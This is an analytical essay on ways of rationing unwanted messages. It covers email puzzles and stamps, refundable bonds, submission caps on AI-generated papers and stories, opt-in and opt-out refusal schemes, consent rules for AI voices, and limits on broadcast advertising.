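Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton objected in *Proof-of-Work Proves Not to Work* (2004) to making computers solve a puzzle before sending each email, because spammers already had many hijacked machines to do the work. They calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable and how hard it would have to be to hold back a spammer with a network of hijacked machines, and got similar answers. Using a large internet provider's sending records, they found that puzzles of that difficulty would prevent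 a significant number of legitimate customers from sending their usual mail.

Figures from Storm, published four years later, support them. The workers that Kanich and colleagues observed handled an average of about 4,600 pharmacy messages each over 26 days, or 176 a day. Ten-second puzzles would have kept each machine busy for only half an hour a day. Limiting a machine to ten messages a day would have required puzzles that took 2.4 hours each, and an ordinary user would have had to wait just as long to send a single email. Many workers were connected for only part of the period, so the real load on a machine would have varied, but the estimate would have to be many times too low for ten-second puzzles to be enough.

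The puzzles also treat people unequally, because an old computer takes much longer to solve them than a new one. Dwork and others later designed puzzles whose solving time depends on the speed of a computer's memory, which varies less between machines. In 2006 Debin Liu and Jean Camp proposed giving easy puzzles to senders with a good record and hard ones to everyone else. That could work, but most of the benefit would come from knowing which senders are good, and a provider that knows this can reject the bad ones without a puzzle. More generally, Chiao and MacKie-Mason point out that technical barriers become cheaper to get around as computing gets cheaper.

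### Bonds that the recipient can keep

Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed charging only for unwanted messages. Under their "attention bond", a stranger writing to someone deposits a small sum with a third party. The recipient reads the message and decides whether to keep the money or return it. Recipients set the amount, so a busy executive might ask for $5 and a student for a few cents.

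The sender's expected cost is the bond multiplied by the chance of losing it. With a 5-cent bond, an old friend who has changed addresses risks almost nothing, while an advertiser who annoys 95 percent of recipients pays an average of 4.75 cents per message. Nobody has to judge the text in advance, because senders usually have some idea whether a message will be welcome, and the bond gives them a reason to hold back messages that won't be.

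Loder and colleagues argued that bonds can leave recipients better off than even a perfect filter, which blocks every message that would waste the recipient's time. With a bond, an advertiser who values the contact at 20 cents can pay 10 cents for attention that the recipient values at 3 cents, and both gain. The argument is correct in theory, but it relies on recipients behaving well. They have a reason to keep every bond, even for messages they were glad to get, and a dishonest person could invite strangers to write just to collect their bonds.

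LinkedIn does something similar inside its own network. Paying members get a monthly allowance of messages to people they don't know, and they get a credit back if the recipient responds within 90 days. LinkedIn can do this because it runs the service both people use and already has the sender's card details. But the recipient gets no money, and the sender gets the credit back even if the reply is a refusal.

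### Why email stayed free

Email has no owner who could introduce such a scheme for everyone. Payments of a fraction of a cent need a system that costs even less to run, and Chiao and MacKie-Mason point out that the infrastructure for this didn't exist. They also argue that email payments would need widespread adoption early on. Stamps are worth nothing to a sender until recipients demand them, but anyone who demands them before others have them loses mail from friends. People were also used to free email, and legitimate senders would probably resist a charge more than its benefits to their recipients justified.

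Flat charges also hurt useful bulk mail. A club that sends a weekly newsletter to 100,000 people who asked for it would pay $52,000 a year at one cent a copy. Recipients could exempt senders they approve, but providers would then need a reliable way to tell those senders from impostors.

Hijacked accounts are the hardest problem because they also undermine the Storm example, which makes stamps look so promising. A tiny stamp would have stopped Storm only if Storm's owners had paid for it, but they sent their messages from other people's computers and could have spent those people's stamps too. At a thousandth of a cent per message, the average victim would have lost less than 5 cents over the whole campaign and never noticed. At one cent, the victims would have paid $3.5 million in total, while the spammers took in $2,732 from customers.

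Prepayment would limit the damage. If every account held at most a dollar's worth of one-cent stamps, the same machines could have sent at most 7.6 million messages, about 2 percent of the actual number. Victims would also have had a reason to clean their computers. A stamp of about a cent is therefore easier to defend than a smaller one, but clubs and charities would again have to bear the cost.

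Mail providers instead limited how many messages each account could send, which requires no payment system. Google, for example, lets a free Gmail account send 500 messages a day. That prevents a mass campaign from a single account, but each infected computer in the Storm botnet sent far fewer than 500 a day on average.

### Rationing under AI

Publishers and other organisations that accept work from strangers had rarely needed to limit submissions, because the time it took to write a story or a research paper kept the number down. Generative AI removed that restraint, and several of these organisations have since imposed limits.

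The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions on 20 February 2023, after receiving more than 500 stories in under three weeks that its editor, Neil Clarke, judged to be machine-written. The magazine paid 12 cents a word, so an accepted 4,000-word story earned $480. A submission fee of a few cents would not have deterred people hoping for that sum, and a fee large enough to deter them would also have driven away writers with little money. Clarke reopened submissions the following month with better screening. He worried that the machine-written stories would lead to more barriers for new and international authors, whom editors are least likely to recognise.

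Amazon took a milder step in September 2023 and limited authors on its self-publishing service to three new titles a day. That allows more than a thousand books a year, far more than almost any human author writes, so the limit restrains only the most automated publishers. They can still publish in bulk if they have enough accounts.

Software projects have had a similar problem with bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, paid more than $100,000 for reports of 87 genuine flaws from 2019 onward. In 2025 fewer than one report in twenty was genuine, and lead developer Daniel Stenberg stopped the rewards at the end of January 2026.

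A refundable deposit might have saved the programme. Suppose a genuine flaw earns $1,000. Someone who submits whatever a chatbot produces, and is right 5 percent of the time, would make an average of $50 per report. If the project kept a $55 deposit whenever a report was wrong, that person would instead lose about $2 per report. An expert who is right 80 percent of the time would forfeit an average of $11 per report and still make about $790. Stenberg had considered such a deposit in 2025. He thought it would probably reduce the number of bad reports, but he considered it hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor the company that handled its reports had a way to collect the money.

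By April 2026 Stenberg said he was getting less slop, though he was spending hours a day on a large number of reports, many of them good. Better AI had improved the reports, but he had no more time to read them. An operator may therefore have to limit submissions even when most of them deserve attention.

### The limit on preprints

The largest experiment in rationing is at arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission meets basic standards. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explained that practical limits used to restrict how fast anyone could produce papers, and moderators stepped in only when someone went well beyond them. From 1 October 2026, each person may submit up to two papers per calendar month and have no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris called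 this a stopgap while the archive improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

Submissions had risen from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. In that last month, the archive also received almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the archive's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. As a result, good papers could wait for days or weeks.

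The archive had already tried narrower measures. In late 2025 it restricted review articles and position papers in computer science. In January 2026 it stopped accepting an academic email address as enough proof of a new author's standing and began requiring an endorsement from an established author. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submitted slop.

Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, the first month of the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has one more day than September, and the daily average rose by only about 1 percent. In 2024, submissions jumped from 20,569 in September to roughly 24,000 in October. The limit may therefore have held back some papers, though one month is too short to tell.

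The record shows that a limit per person can do little about the total. At two papers each, 42,152 submissions require at least 21,076 different submitters. If most of the growth comes from tens of thousands of researchers who each write slightly more with AI's help, a limit of two will hardly affect it. The limit can still protect moderators from the few people Dietterich described, which was its more immediate purpose.

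The rule applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns submitting. A researcher who works alone can't do that. Counting each paper against all its authors would prevent turn-taking, but a doctoral student could then be unable to post a paper because a senior co-author had used up the month's allowance.

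Avasthi (2026), who wrote her criticism with help from the chatbot Claude, objects to the principle. She argues that the limit ties the pace of scientific publishing to how much time volunteers have rather than how much research people are doing. She says scientists who use AI and automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days, and that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the answers. Rejected papers also count toward the limit, so someone whose first two papers are rejected has to wait until the next month to submit a third, however good it is.

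Her objection is strongest for productive researchers whose papers are sound, and by late 2026 AI was producing enough real mathematics and science for that group to matter. But removing the limit would not give moderators more time. They would still have to choose which papers to delay, and the researchers who submitted the most would take up the largest share of their time.

The AI conference IJCAI instead charged $100 for each submission to its 2026 meeting. It waived the fee when none of a paper's authors had another paper under review there, and promised the proceeds to the reviewing community. Prolific authors can keep submitting if they think the extra papers are worth the money. A well-funded laboratory can easily pay $100, but a student in a poor country who has contributed to two papers may be unable to.

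## Letting recipients refuse

Charges and quotas restrict both wanted and unwanted messages. A right of refusal is more selective because it stops only messages that somebody has objected to, but its effect depends largely on who may object.

### From the Charleston bonfire to the householder's veto

The American Anti-Slavery Society aimed its 1835 mailing at ministers, leading businessmen and public figures in the South. According to Southern Spaces, the evangelical philanthropists Arthur and Lewis Tappan funded it. On the night of 29 July, a group of men broke into the Charleston post office through a window and took the mail sacks. The historian Richard John says in BackStory's *How Much Is Too Much* that they burned the papers the next night before a crowd of 2,000, about a seventh of the city's white population.

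Postal officials themselves then suppressed the papers. Charleston's postmaster, Alfred Huger, had later mail brought in under guard and kept the abolitionist papers in his office, according to the Zinn Education Project. The New York postmaster refused to send any more, according to BuzzFeed News' *The Post Office Has Always Been Political*. Postmaster General Amos Kendall accepted both decisions, writing that postal officers had to obey the law but had a "higher" obligation to their communities. President Andrew Jackson asked Congress to make the policy law. Congress instead forbade postmasters to detain mail unlawfully, but many Southern postmasters continued to do so.

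Many people on the society's list would have thrown the papers away, but none of them got to choose, including any minister who might have wanted to read them. The crowd and the postmasters objected to the argument against slavery and to what might happen if it spread, not to the trouble the papers caused recipients.

In 1967, after complaints about sexual advertising in the post had risen from 50,000 to 250,000 a year, Congress gave recipients the power to refuse it. Anyone who received an advertisement that they personally considered "erotically arousing or sexually provocative" could have the Post Office order the sender to stop mailing them. The sender also had to delete their name from its mailing lists. Mail-order firms sued, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970).

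The Supreme Court held that an order stopped everything the sender might post to that person, not only advertisements similar to the first one, as the lower court had thought. To enforce a ban on "similar" mail, a postmaster would have to read and judge each new item, which the justices thought came too close to censorship. On their reading, the Post Office had to check only whether the first item was an advertisement and whether the sender had written again more than 30 days after receiving the order. Householders could use the law even against a dry goods catalogue, without having to justify themselves. The Court admitted that people might miss ideas they ought to hear, but said that nobody has a right to press even good ideas on someone unwilling to receive them.

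Officials can also interfere by choosing which mail needs the recipient's consent. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Recipients decided whether the mail was delivered, but the government had singled out one viewpoint and made people go on record as wanting to read it.

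### When people do nothing

Under the 1967 law, people had to make a separate request for each mailer, and could do so only after that mailer had sent them something. Preference lists save some of this work. The American direct mail trade association set one up in 1971 so that people could ask all its members to stop with one request. But firms outside the association can ignore the list, and it doesn't cover leaflets that carry no name.

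A sticker on the letterbox can stop those leaflets if distributors respect it. France introduced its "Stop Pub" opt-out sticker in 2004. The French government's *Rapport d'évaluation de l'expérimentation « Oui Pub »* (2024) cites surveys from around 2020 in which about 17 percent of people had put one up, but 70 percent favoured delivering leaflets only to people who ask for them. Many people apparently disliked the leaflets, but not enough to find a sticker. Of those who had one, 57 percent said that some leaflets still came.

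Several places have tried an opt-in system instead. Amsterdam switched from opt-out on 1 January 2018. Seven Dutch municipalities studied in *Banning Unsolicited Store Flyers* switched between 2018 and 2020, and 14 French areas tested a "Oui Pub" ("yes to ads") sticker from May 2022 to April 2025. The Amsterdam figures in the table come from VU Amsterdam's *Changing letterbox stickers from YES to NO reduces paper waste in Amsterdam* (2023). The French row is inferred from the share of letterboxes with stickers, assuming that distributors obeyed them.

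| Place | Households getting leaflets under opt-out | Households getting leaflets under opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 55% | 15% |
| Seven Dutch municipalities | about 75% | 37.5% |
| French trial areas | about 83% (national figure) | about 7% |

In all these places, the default applied to the many people who never expressed a preference. If many of them had valued the leaflets, opt-in would have hurt them and the shops. *Banning Unsolicited Store Flyers* tested this by comparing purchase records from about 900 households in the seven municipalities with those of similar households elsewhere. Total spending, the number of shopping trips and the choice of shops barely changed. Households that stopped getting leaflets bought slightly fewer goods on promotion, a drop of less than one percentage point.

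That result is surprising, because 54 percent of Dutch households that receive leaflets say they would miss them. The most likely explanation is that the people who used leaflets asked to keep them. If so, the study shows that opt-in separated people who use leaflets from those who don't, not that leaflets are useless. Gabel and colleagues (2024), cited in the study, found that during a three-week suspension of leaflets in the pandemic, households did shift purchases from retailers that use leaflets to retailers that don't.

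The effect on paper waste is less certain. Endendijk and Botzen (2023), in *A default nudge in waste management*, compared Amsterdam with other Dutch cities and found that opt-in reduced paper waste by 5.3 to 11 percent. In the French trial areas, paper waste fell by an average of 48 percent, perhaps partly because far more households there had been receiving leaflets. But the French figure only compares waste before and after, and leaflets were declining across the country. Their total weight fell from about 900,000 tonnes a year before the pandemic to about 400,000 in 2023, as printing costs rose and retailers moved promotions online. The French government concluded that the trial very probably contributed but could not say how much. The Amsterdam estimate is a better guide to the rule's own effect.

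Opt-in also had drawbacks in France. Supermarkets reported no significant harm, but toy shops and small local businesses with few other ways to reach customers did worse. The leaflet distributor MILEE collapsed and laid off its workers, although retailers' national decisions to drop leaflets contributed heavily to its collapse. Only 51 percent of residents knew whether their area was in the trial, so some people who wanted leaflets probably stopped getting them without knowing why.

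The government went back to opt-out on 1 May 2025, even though 63 percent of residents wanted "Oui Pub" extended. *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser le dispositif « Oui Pub »* (Dezarnaud, Grelier and colleagues, 2025) proposed making it national, with fines of €150 per violation. The bill puts opposition among residents at 1 percent, but that counts only those who opposed it because they were unhappy with how the trial had worked. The figure for all opponents in the evaluation was 6 percent.

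### Do Not Call

The United States applied the idea of a single list to telephone selling. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, opened the Do Not Call Registry on 27 June 2003, and people added more than 10 million numbers in four days. Telemarketers must remove registered numbers from their call lists. Charities are exempt, and a firm may still call anyone who has bought from it in the past 18 months.

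The early results looked excellent. *Do Not Call Registry Is Working Finds Harris Poll*, in American City & County, reported a January 2004 poll that found 57 percent of adults had signed up. A quarter of them had received no sales calls since, and another 53 percent had received far fewer. A second survey, which the Federal Trade Commission cited as proof of overwhelming success, found that registered people got 6 calls a month and unregistered people got 22. Respondents also reported 80 percent fewer calls after registering. The GAO, the auditor for Congress, called that last figure questionable because it relied on people's memory of how many calls they used to get. Even if both surveys were wrong by a wide margin, they would still show that calls fell steeply.

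The list worked because most telemarketers were real businesses with reputations to protect, and because phone companies recorded where each call came from in order to bill for it. Both conditions weakened as internet calling spread. A caller abroad could now place huge numbers of recorded calls, or robocalls, for very little money and display a false number. The Federal Trade Commission's *Biennial Report to Congress* (2025) gives the number of robocall complaints it received:

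| Period | Robocall complaints per month |
|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2009 | about 63,000 |
| Fiscal 2017 | more than 375,000 |
| Fiscal 2024 | about 92,000 |
| Fiscal 2025 | about 133,000 |

Complaints are an imperfect measure of calls, since people may stop reporting them. But the registry kept growing, to 258.5 million numbers in September 2025, so its size can't explain why complaints rose and then fell. The FTC partly credits the fall to its pursuit of the internet phone companies that carried illegal calls. The registry still restrains law-abiding firms, but not fraudsters, who don't consult it.

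### Why email got no such list

The American CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 is an opt-out law. A company may email anyone until that person objects, and then has ten business days to stop. Its messages must include a working way to unsubscribe and must not disguise who sent them. A European directive of 2002 instead requires consent first, except that a firm may email its own customers about similar products.

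The European rule protects people much better from companies that obey the law, because an opt-out law lets every company send one message before the recipient can refuse. The United States has more than 30 million businesses. If one in a thousand of them sent a person one such email each year, that person would get about 82 a day.

Neither rule did much about companies that didn't obey. The Federal Trade Commission's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) gives the example of Britain, where spam rose from 54.9 percent of email in December 2003, when the consent rule took effect, to 60.1 percent the following April. Four months of figures without a comparison group are weak evidence, and most of the increase since June 2003 came before the law, but the figures don't show a drop. FTC staff examined about 1,000 spam messages in 2003 and judged that 84.5 percent were deceptive on their face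 or advertised something illegitimate. People who already ignored the laws against fraud were unlikely to respect a rule about consent.

Congress had also asked the FTC to plan a do-not-email list modelled on Do Not Call. The agency interviewed people at 56 organisations, hired three computer scientists and advised against the list, mainly because it would have been valuable to spammers. Telemarketers can find working phone numbers in a directory or by dialling in sequence. Email addresses have no directory, and spammers who guess at them send so many undeliverable messages that mail providers start blocking everything they send. A list of some 300 million live addresses would have spared them the guessing. The FTC estimated that even at a cent each, the addresses would have been worth $3 million.

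The companies that wanted to build the list proposed three safeguards, and the FTC found a flaw in each:

- *Central checking.* Marketers would send their lists to the government, which would return them with the registered addresses removed. A spammer could compare the two versions, and every missing address would be a live one.
- *Hashing.* The list would hold only scrambled versions of the addresses, made with the same kind of one-way function as Hashcash. A spammer who obtained it could scramble his own guesses and look for matches.
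- *Planted addresses.* The agency would add fake addresses and watch for spam sent to them. That would reveal a leak only after the damage, and often not who was responsible.

One consumer group, the National Consumers League, disagreed. It argued that spammers would avoid registered addresses because their owners were the least likely to buy. Avoiding them would make sense for a mailer paying 50 cents a letter, but a spammer saves almost nothing by skipping an address.

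Punishing spammers was no more promising. One large internet provider collected 45 million messages in accounts set up to catch spam, but could link only 2.6 million to anyone. It identified 271 parties and had enough evidence to sue or warn 91 of them, after about 133 hours of legal work on each. The FTC therefore wanted email providers to adopt a way to verify where messages came from before it would consider a list.

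Refusal works when someone can find and punish the senders who ignore it. A sender has a reason to respect a refusal when the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds what the message would earn. Amsterdam can charge repeat offenders €500 for each wrongly delivered leaflet, according to the trade publication RetailTrends. If a leaflet earns 10 cents, catching more than one violation in 5,000 is enough. That is feasible because the leaflet names the advertiser and the resident can report it. According to RetailTrends, residents made about 2,000 reports in the first year, and the city first pursued the companies with the most reports. Spammers were so unlikely to be caught that a bigger fine would have made little difference.

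### Consent for AI voices

American law is stricter about recorded calls than about live ones. The Federal Trade Commission's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) explains that a company needs a person's written permission before making a sales robocall, whether or not the number is on the registry. The 1991 law behind this rule refers to an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that this includes AI-generated voices, so callers who use them generally need prior consent.

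The ruling came a few weeks after thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The call displayed a false number, but investigators traced it through the phone companies, and the FCC later fined the political consultant behind it $6 million.

The ruling substantially restricts law-abiding firms. A human caller may ring a stranger whose number isn't on the registry, but an AI caller needs permission first. So even at $3 an hour, AI speech doesn't give a legitimate company a cheap way to phone the whole country. Like the European email rule, the ruling requires the sender to get permission before the first message, and no one has to judge what the caller says.

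The protection has gaps. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, federal trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law when people sue under it. The FCC's ruling covers only voices, not the AI-written text conversations that political campaigns reportedly use. A fraudster who imitates a grandchild's voice from overseas will not ask for consent. As AI voices become harder to tell from human ones, the person who picks up may not know there is a violation to report.

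### Refusing a kind of content

Many people who complain about AI content on social media object to the material itself, not to a particular sender, so the remedy in *Rowan*, which stops one sender at a time, doesn't suit them. Suppose 40 of the 200 posts in someone's daily feed are AI-generated, each from a different account. Blocking all 40 accounts does almost nothing, because the ranking system can fill the gaps with posts from 40 others, and blocked users can open new accounts for free.

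Platforms have started to offer other controls. According to *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026), Pinterest lets users limit the amount of AI content in their feeds, and LinkedIn lets them report AI slop in comments. Instagram lets people stop others from using AI to remix their posts, which protects them as authors rather than as readers. Snapchat has gone further and stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos to anyone in Spotlight, its short-video feed.

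A switch like Pinterest's requires somebody to decide which posts count as AI-generated, the kind of judgement that the Supreme Court did not want postmasters to make. It is less troubling here because the platform is not a government, its software already sorts every post, and the user has asked for the sorting. But users can't easily check the result, which depends on labels and detectors, and they have to trust a company that may be promoting its own AI tools. Hutchinson notes that platforms encourage people to use AI while trying to contain what it produces.

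The category of AI content is also a poor match for some complaints. A switch that hides it would remove exactly what bothers a person who objects to AI art on principle, perhaps because companies trained their models on artists' work without permission. But someone who is tired of junk wants to refuse carelessness, which is much harder to define than the use of AI. For them, the switch would remove a physics teacher's careful animation along with the fake recipes, and leave all the junk that people made by hand. As AI models improve, more of what it hides will be worth seeing.

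The letterbox trials also suggest that the default setting will matter more than the option to change it. Pinterest's control is an opt-out, and if its users behave like French householders, most of those who would like less AI content will never change the setting. Snapchat's rule applies to everyone, including people who enjoy the videos. Hutchinson expects some platform to ban AI content altogether, which would leave users no choice. A platform could instead leave AI content out of its recommendations unless a user asks for it, just as Amsterdam households receive leaflets only if they ask for them. If requests were as rare as they are for leaflets there, about one user in seven would opt in.

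## Limits on advertising on radio and television

A household can refuse leaflets and still get its letters, but a radio listener in the 1920s could not refuse an advertisement without missing part of the programme, so any limit had to come from the stations or the government. Stations were much easier to control than people who send mail or email. Two stations on the same wavelength in the same area interfere with each other, so somebody had to decide who could broadcast. The National Archives' *Hoover and the Growth of Radio* (2026) quotes Herbert Hoover, US secretary of commerce in the 1920s, as saying that the sixty stations operating by the end of 1921 were "violently stepping on the feet of each other's wave lengths". From 1927 every American station needed a federal licence, which the government could refuse to renew.

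Airtime was also limited because there are "only sixty minutes to each hour", as Judge Harold Greene pointed out in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (1982). A station that adds a minute of commercials has to cut a minute of something else, while a spammer can always send another email. Viewers could also check how much time a station had sold by timing its commercials.

### Early objections and the British licence fee

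The New York Times' *Radio Problem Created by Advertising* (August 1922) complained about stations that spoiled concerts by broadcasting the price of eggs. Listeners had to retune their sets to get past the advertising, and lost the concert while they did. In a speech reprinted by American Heritage, Hoover had told a radio conference earlier that year that it was inconceivable to let the new medium be "drowned in advertising chatter". The conference's members included military officers, civil servants and engineers, according to Radio Service Bulletin's *Report of Department of Commerce Conference on Radio Telephony* (1922). They recommended a complete ban on direct advertising, but the government did not impose one.

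Early radio stations had difficulty paying for programmes. They could not restrict their signals to people who had paid, and performers would not work for free forever. United States Early Radio History describes how the telephone company AT&T began promoting advertising as the answer in early 1922. The company at first claimed that its patents gave it a monopoly on radio advertising, but a settlement in 1923 opened the way for other stations to sell time.

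Britain charged listeners instead. Anyone with a receiver had to buy a licence from the Post Office, at first for ten shillings a year, and part of the money went to the BBC. A government committee advised in 1923 against relying on advertising, and the BBC's domestic channels still carry none. The fee removed the BBC's reason to sell its audience's attention, so nobody had to monitor how many commercials it broadcast. But people had to pay whether or not they liked the programmes, and the fee is harder to justify now that many people watch other services online. The government is considering a new funding model that could include users of streaming services, according to MediaGuru's *BBC chce rozšířit okruh plátců poplatku*.

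### The American broadcasters' code

American regulators disliked excessive advertising but avoided setting a legal maximum. Wicks (1989), in *The Effect of Market Structure, Profitability and Organization Size on Commercialization, Clutter*, traces this policy to 1928, when the radio commission declared that any benefit to advertisers must be secondary to the public interest. From 1961 the staff of its successor, the FCC, referred a licence application to the commissioners if the station planned more than 12 minutes of commercials an hour. In 1973 the FCC raised that threshold to 16 minutes.

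The stricter limits came from the National Association of Broadcasters, a trade association that had published a television code since 1952. By the time of the court case, the code allowed stations affiliated with a network 9½ minutes of commercials an hour in prime time and 16 minutes at other times. More than 65 percent of commercial stations subscribed in 1978, and they accounted for about 85 percent of viewing. The formal penalty for breaking the code was losing the right to display a seal of good practice. Greene found that the code had much more force in practice, because national advertisers needed compliant commercials to get onto the networks.

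The Justice Department sued the association in 1979. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982) describes the limits as competitors restricting the supply of what they sold, which normally raises the price. The association replied that it was protecting viewers. Both could be right, since fewer commercials mean higher prices for advertisers and more programme for viewers. The code let hundreds of rival stations behave somewhat like Anderson and de Palma's single owner of a message channel, who would also restrict messages for profit. *Television Program Quality and Restrictions on the Number of Commercials*, a Federal Trade Commission working paper by Beales, models the association as the manager of a cartel. The code was strictest in prime time, when commercials earned the most, as a cartel's rules would be. But prime time also had the most viewers, so a code meant to protect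 them might have been strictest then too.

No court decided whether the time limits were legal. In March 1982 Greene struck down only a rule against advertising two products in a commercial of less than a minute, which forced small firms to buy more time than they wanted. He left the time limits for a trial, but the two sides settled first and the association agreed to drop the limits. A campaign group, Action for Children's Television, asked him to preserve them for children's programmes. Greene expressed sympathy in his November ruling, *United States v. National Ass'n of Broadcasters* (1982), but held that only Congress could exempt an industry from competition law. Each station remained free to set its own limit.

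According to NZPA's *U.S. removes restriction on adverts*, broadcasting officials said the settlement might eventually end all the code's restrictions, including those on the content of advertisements. The association later abandoned the whole code, and the FCC dropped its own guideline in 1984. Congress restored a limit for children's television in 1990. The U.S. Code's *47 USC 303a* sets it at 10.5 minutes of advertising an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays.

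### What happened when the limits went

Little seemed to change at first. Wicks surveyed 476 stations in the late 1980s and found that most still kept within the old limits. Stations with a policy on advertising time reported slightly more commercials (14 minutes 36 seconds an hour) than stations without one (13 minutes 22 seconds), though the difference could be due to chance. Earlier studies had put the average at about 10 or 11 minutes an hour. Advertising had probably grown within the limits, but the earlier studies covered different stations.

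The longer-term trend was upward. The table combines figures from Greene, Next TV's *Clutter rules the airwaves* and Time, which reported measurements by the ratings company Nielsen.

| Period | What the figure covers | Minutes and seconds per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Until 1982 | Code limit on commercials in prime time, network affiliates | 9:30 |
| November 2001 | Commercials, promotions and credits in prime time, four largest networks | 16:08 |
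| 2009 | Commercials, broadcast networks | 13:25 |
| 2013 | Commercials, broadcast networks | 14:15 |
| 2009 | Commercials, cable | 14:27 |
| 2013 | Commercials, cable | 15:38 |

The rows measure different things. In 2001 promotions and credits took up about 4 minutes 10 seconds an hour on UPN, a smaller network. If the four largest networks were similar, they showed about 12 minutes of commercials an hour in prime time, a quarter more than the code had allowed. Mark Ramsey Media's *When it comes to commercial interruptions, TV leads the way* quotes a USA Today report that a typical one-hour series had shrunk from nearly 48 minutes in the 1980s to less than 42. Ending the limits therefore led to noticeably more advertising, but the increase was far smaller than the growth of email spam. Nielsen's averages, which don't appear to be restricted to prime time, are still below the 16 minutes an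 hour that the code allowed for the rest of the day.

Viewers probably did much to restrain advertising. *A Two-Sided, Empirical Model of Television Advertising and Viewing Markets* estimates that a popular network that cut its advertising time by 10 percent would typically gain about 25 percent more viewers if its rivals did nothing. The network would then show 90 percent as many commercials to 125 percent as many viewers, so total views of its commercials would rise by 12.5 percent. If the gain were that large and lasted, networks would have had good reason to cut back already, so either the estimate is too high or rivals would quickly copy the cut and win the viewers back.

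Advertisers also competed with one another for viewers' attention. The share of 15-second commercials rose from 35 to 44 percent between 2009 and 2013, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TV networks load up on commercials* (2014). The average price of a 30-second prime-time commercial fell from $8,900 to $7,800, although total spending grew. Wicks cites research that viewers remember only about four commercials at a time, so a longer break does little to increase the number they remember.

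Competition from streaming had mixed effects on the amount of advertising. Most cable companies increased their advertising as viewers left, according to Next TV's *Cable Nets Run More Ads as Streamers Steal Eyeballs*, presumably to make up for lost income. NBCUniversal cut its cable advertising slightly to 11.8 minutes an hour and promised no more than five minutes an hour on its new streaming service, where it had more reason to limit advertising because it was trying to attract an audience.

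### British limits on minutes

British commercial television began in 1955 with a limit on advertising that averaged six minutes an hour. The *Code on the Scheduling of Television*, published by the communications regulator Ofcom, now limits every channel to 12 minutes in any clock hour. The main public service channels that carry advertising, such as ITV and Channel 4, may average no more than seven minutes an hour over the day and eight between 6 pm and 11 pm. Other channels may average up to nine.

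A limit set as an average lets stations show more advertising in some hours than in others. Ofcom's *Quantity and scheduling of television advertising on public service channels* (2023) explains that the channels usually show their full 40 minutes between 6 pm and 11 pm. They tend to put 12 minutes into each of the popular hours from 8 pm to 10 pm, which leaves 16 minutes for the other three hours, when they usually show the news. Most viewers therefore see more advertising per hour than the average.

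In April 2023 Ofcom proposed relaxing the stricter rules to allow each channel 48 more minutes of advertising a day, 20 of them in the evening. It had some evidence that viewers would tolerate this. When it let the channels make up advertising time lost during the national mourning in 2022, most viewers did not necessarily notice the increase. But Ofcom decided in September to keep the rules, mainly because extra evening commercials would probably have displaced some of the news.

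Limits also cost broadcasters money that could pay for programmes. *Regulation of television advertising* (Anderson, 2005) shows that an unregulated market can produce too much or too little advertising, depending on how much it annoys viewers and what it is worth to advertisers and buyers. Even where there is too much, a limit can leave viewers worse off if channels respond with cheaper or less varied programmes. Conversely, Ofcom could not be sure that channels allowed more advertising would spend the extra income on programmes. Restrictions on advertising particular products can also reduce income. ITV named rules on advertising less healthy food among the causes of weak advertising demand in late 2026, alongside the economy and competition from streaming, according to *ITV reports 'weakened' ad demand in H2* (The Media Leader, 2026).

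### Answering cigarette advertisements, then banning them

Cigarettes provide the best-studied test of whether it is better to answer persuasive advertising or remove it. In 1967, after a complaint from the lawyer John Banzhaf, the FCC ruled that stations showing cigarette commercials had to give significant time to the case against smoking. The ruling applied the fairness doctrine, which required stations to present opposing views on controversial public issues. Stations then showed roughly one anti-smoking message for every three or four cigarette commercials. In one message, the actor William Talman, who was dying of lung cancer, urged viewers not to smoke.

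Congress then banned cigarette commercials on radio and television from 2 January 1971. With no commercials to answer, stations no longer had to carry the replies, and most of them disappeared. Official estimates of consumption show a fall followed by a partial recovery:

| Year | Cigarettes per American adult |
|---|---|
| 1967 | 4,280 |
| 1970 | 3,985 |
| 1973 | 4,148 |

Cigarette consumption fell by 7 percent in the three years after 1967 and rose by 4 percent in the three years after 1970. In a 1972 study of national sales, the economist James Hamilton estimated that the anti-smoking messages reduced smoking several times as much as cigarette advertising increased it. Eugene Lewit, Douglas Coate and Michael Grossman reported in 1981 that the teenage smoking rate was 3 percentage points lower while the messages were on the air than in the 16 months before.

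These studies can't fully separate the effect of the messages from the effects of other changes. Several states raised cigarette taxes in the late 1960s, and people were still absorbing the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and cancer. In a 1977 study of the whole anti-smoking campaign, Kenneth Warner found that individual events such as that report had small, temporary effects, but smoking would have been 20 to 30 percent higher in 1975 without the campaign. This suggests that the messages mattered partly because they were part of a longer campaign.

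The increase after 1970 does not show that cigarette advertising was harmless. If commercials raised smoking by 2 percent and the replies lowered it by 5 percent, removing both would raise smoking by about 3 percent, while removing only the commercials would reduce it. Any effect on whether teenagers started smoking would also take years to show up in total sales.

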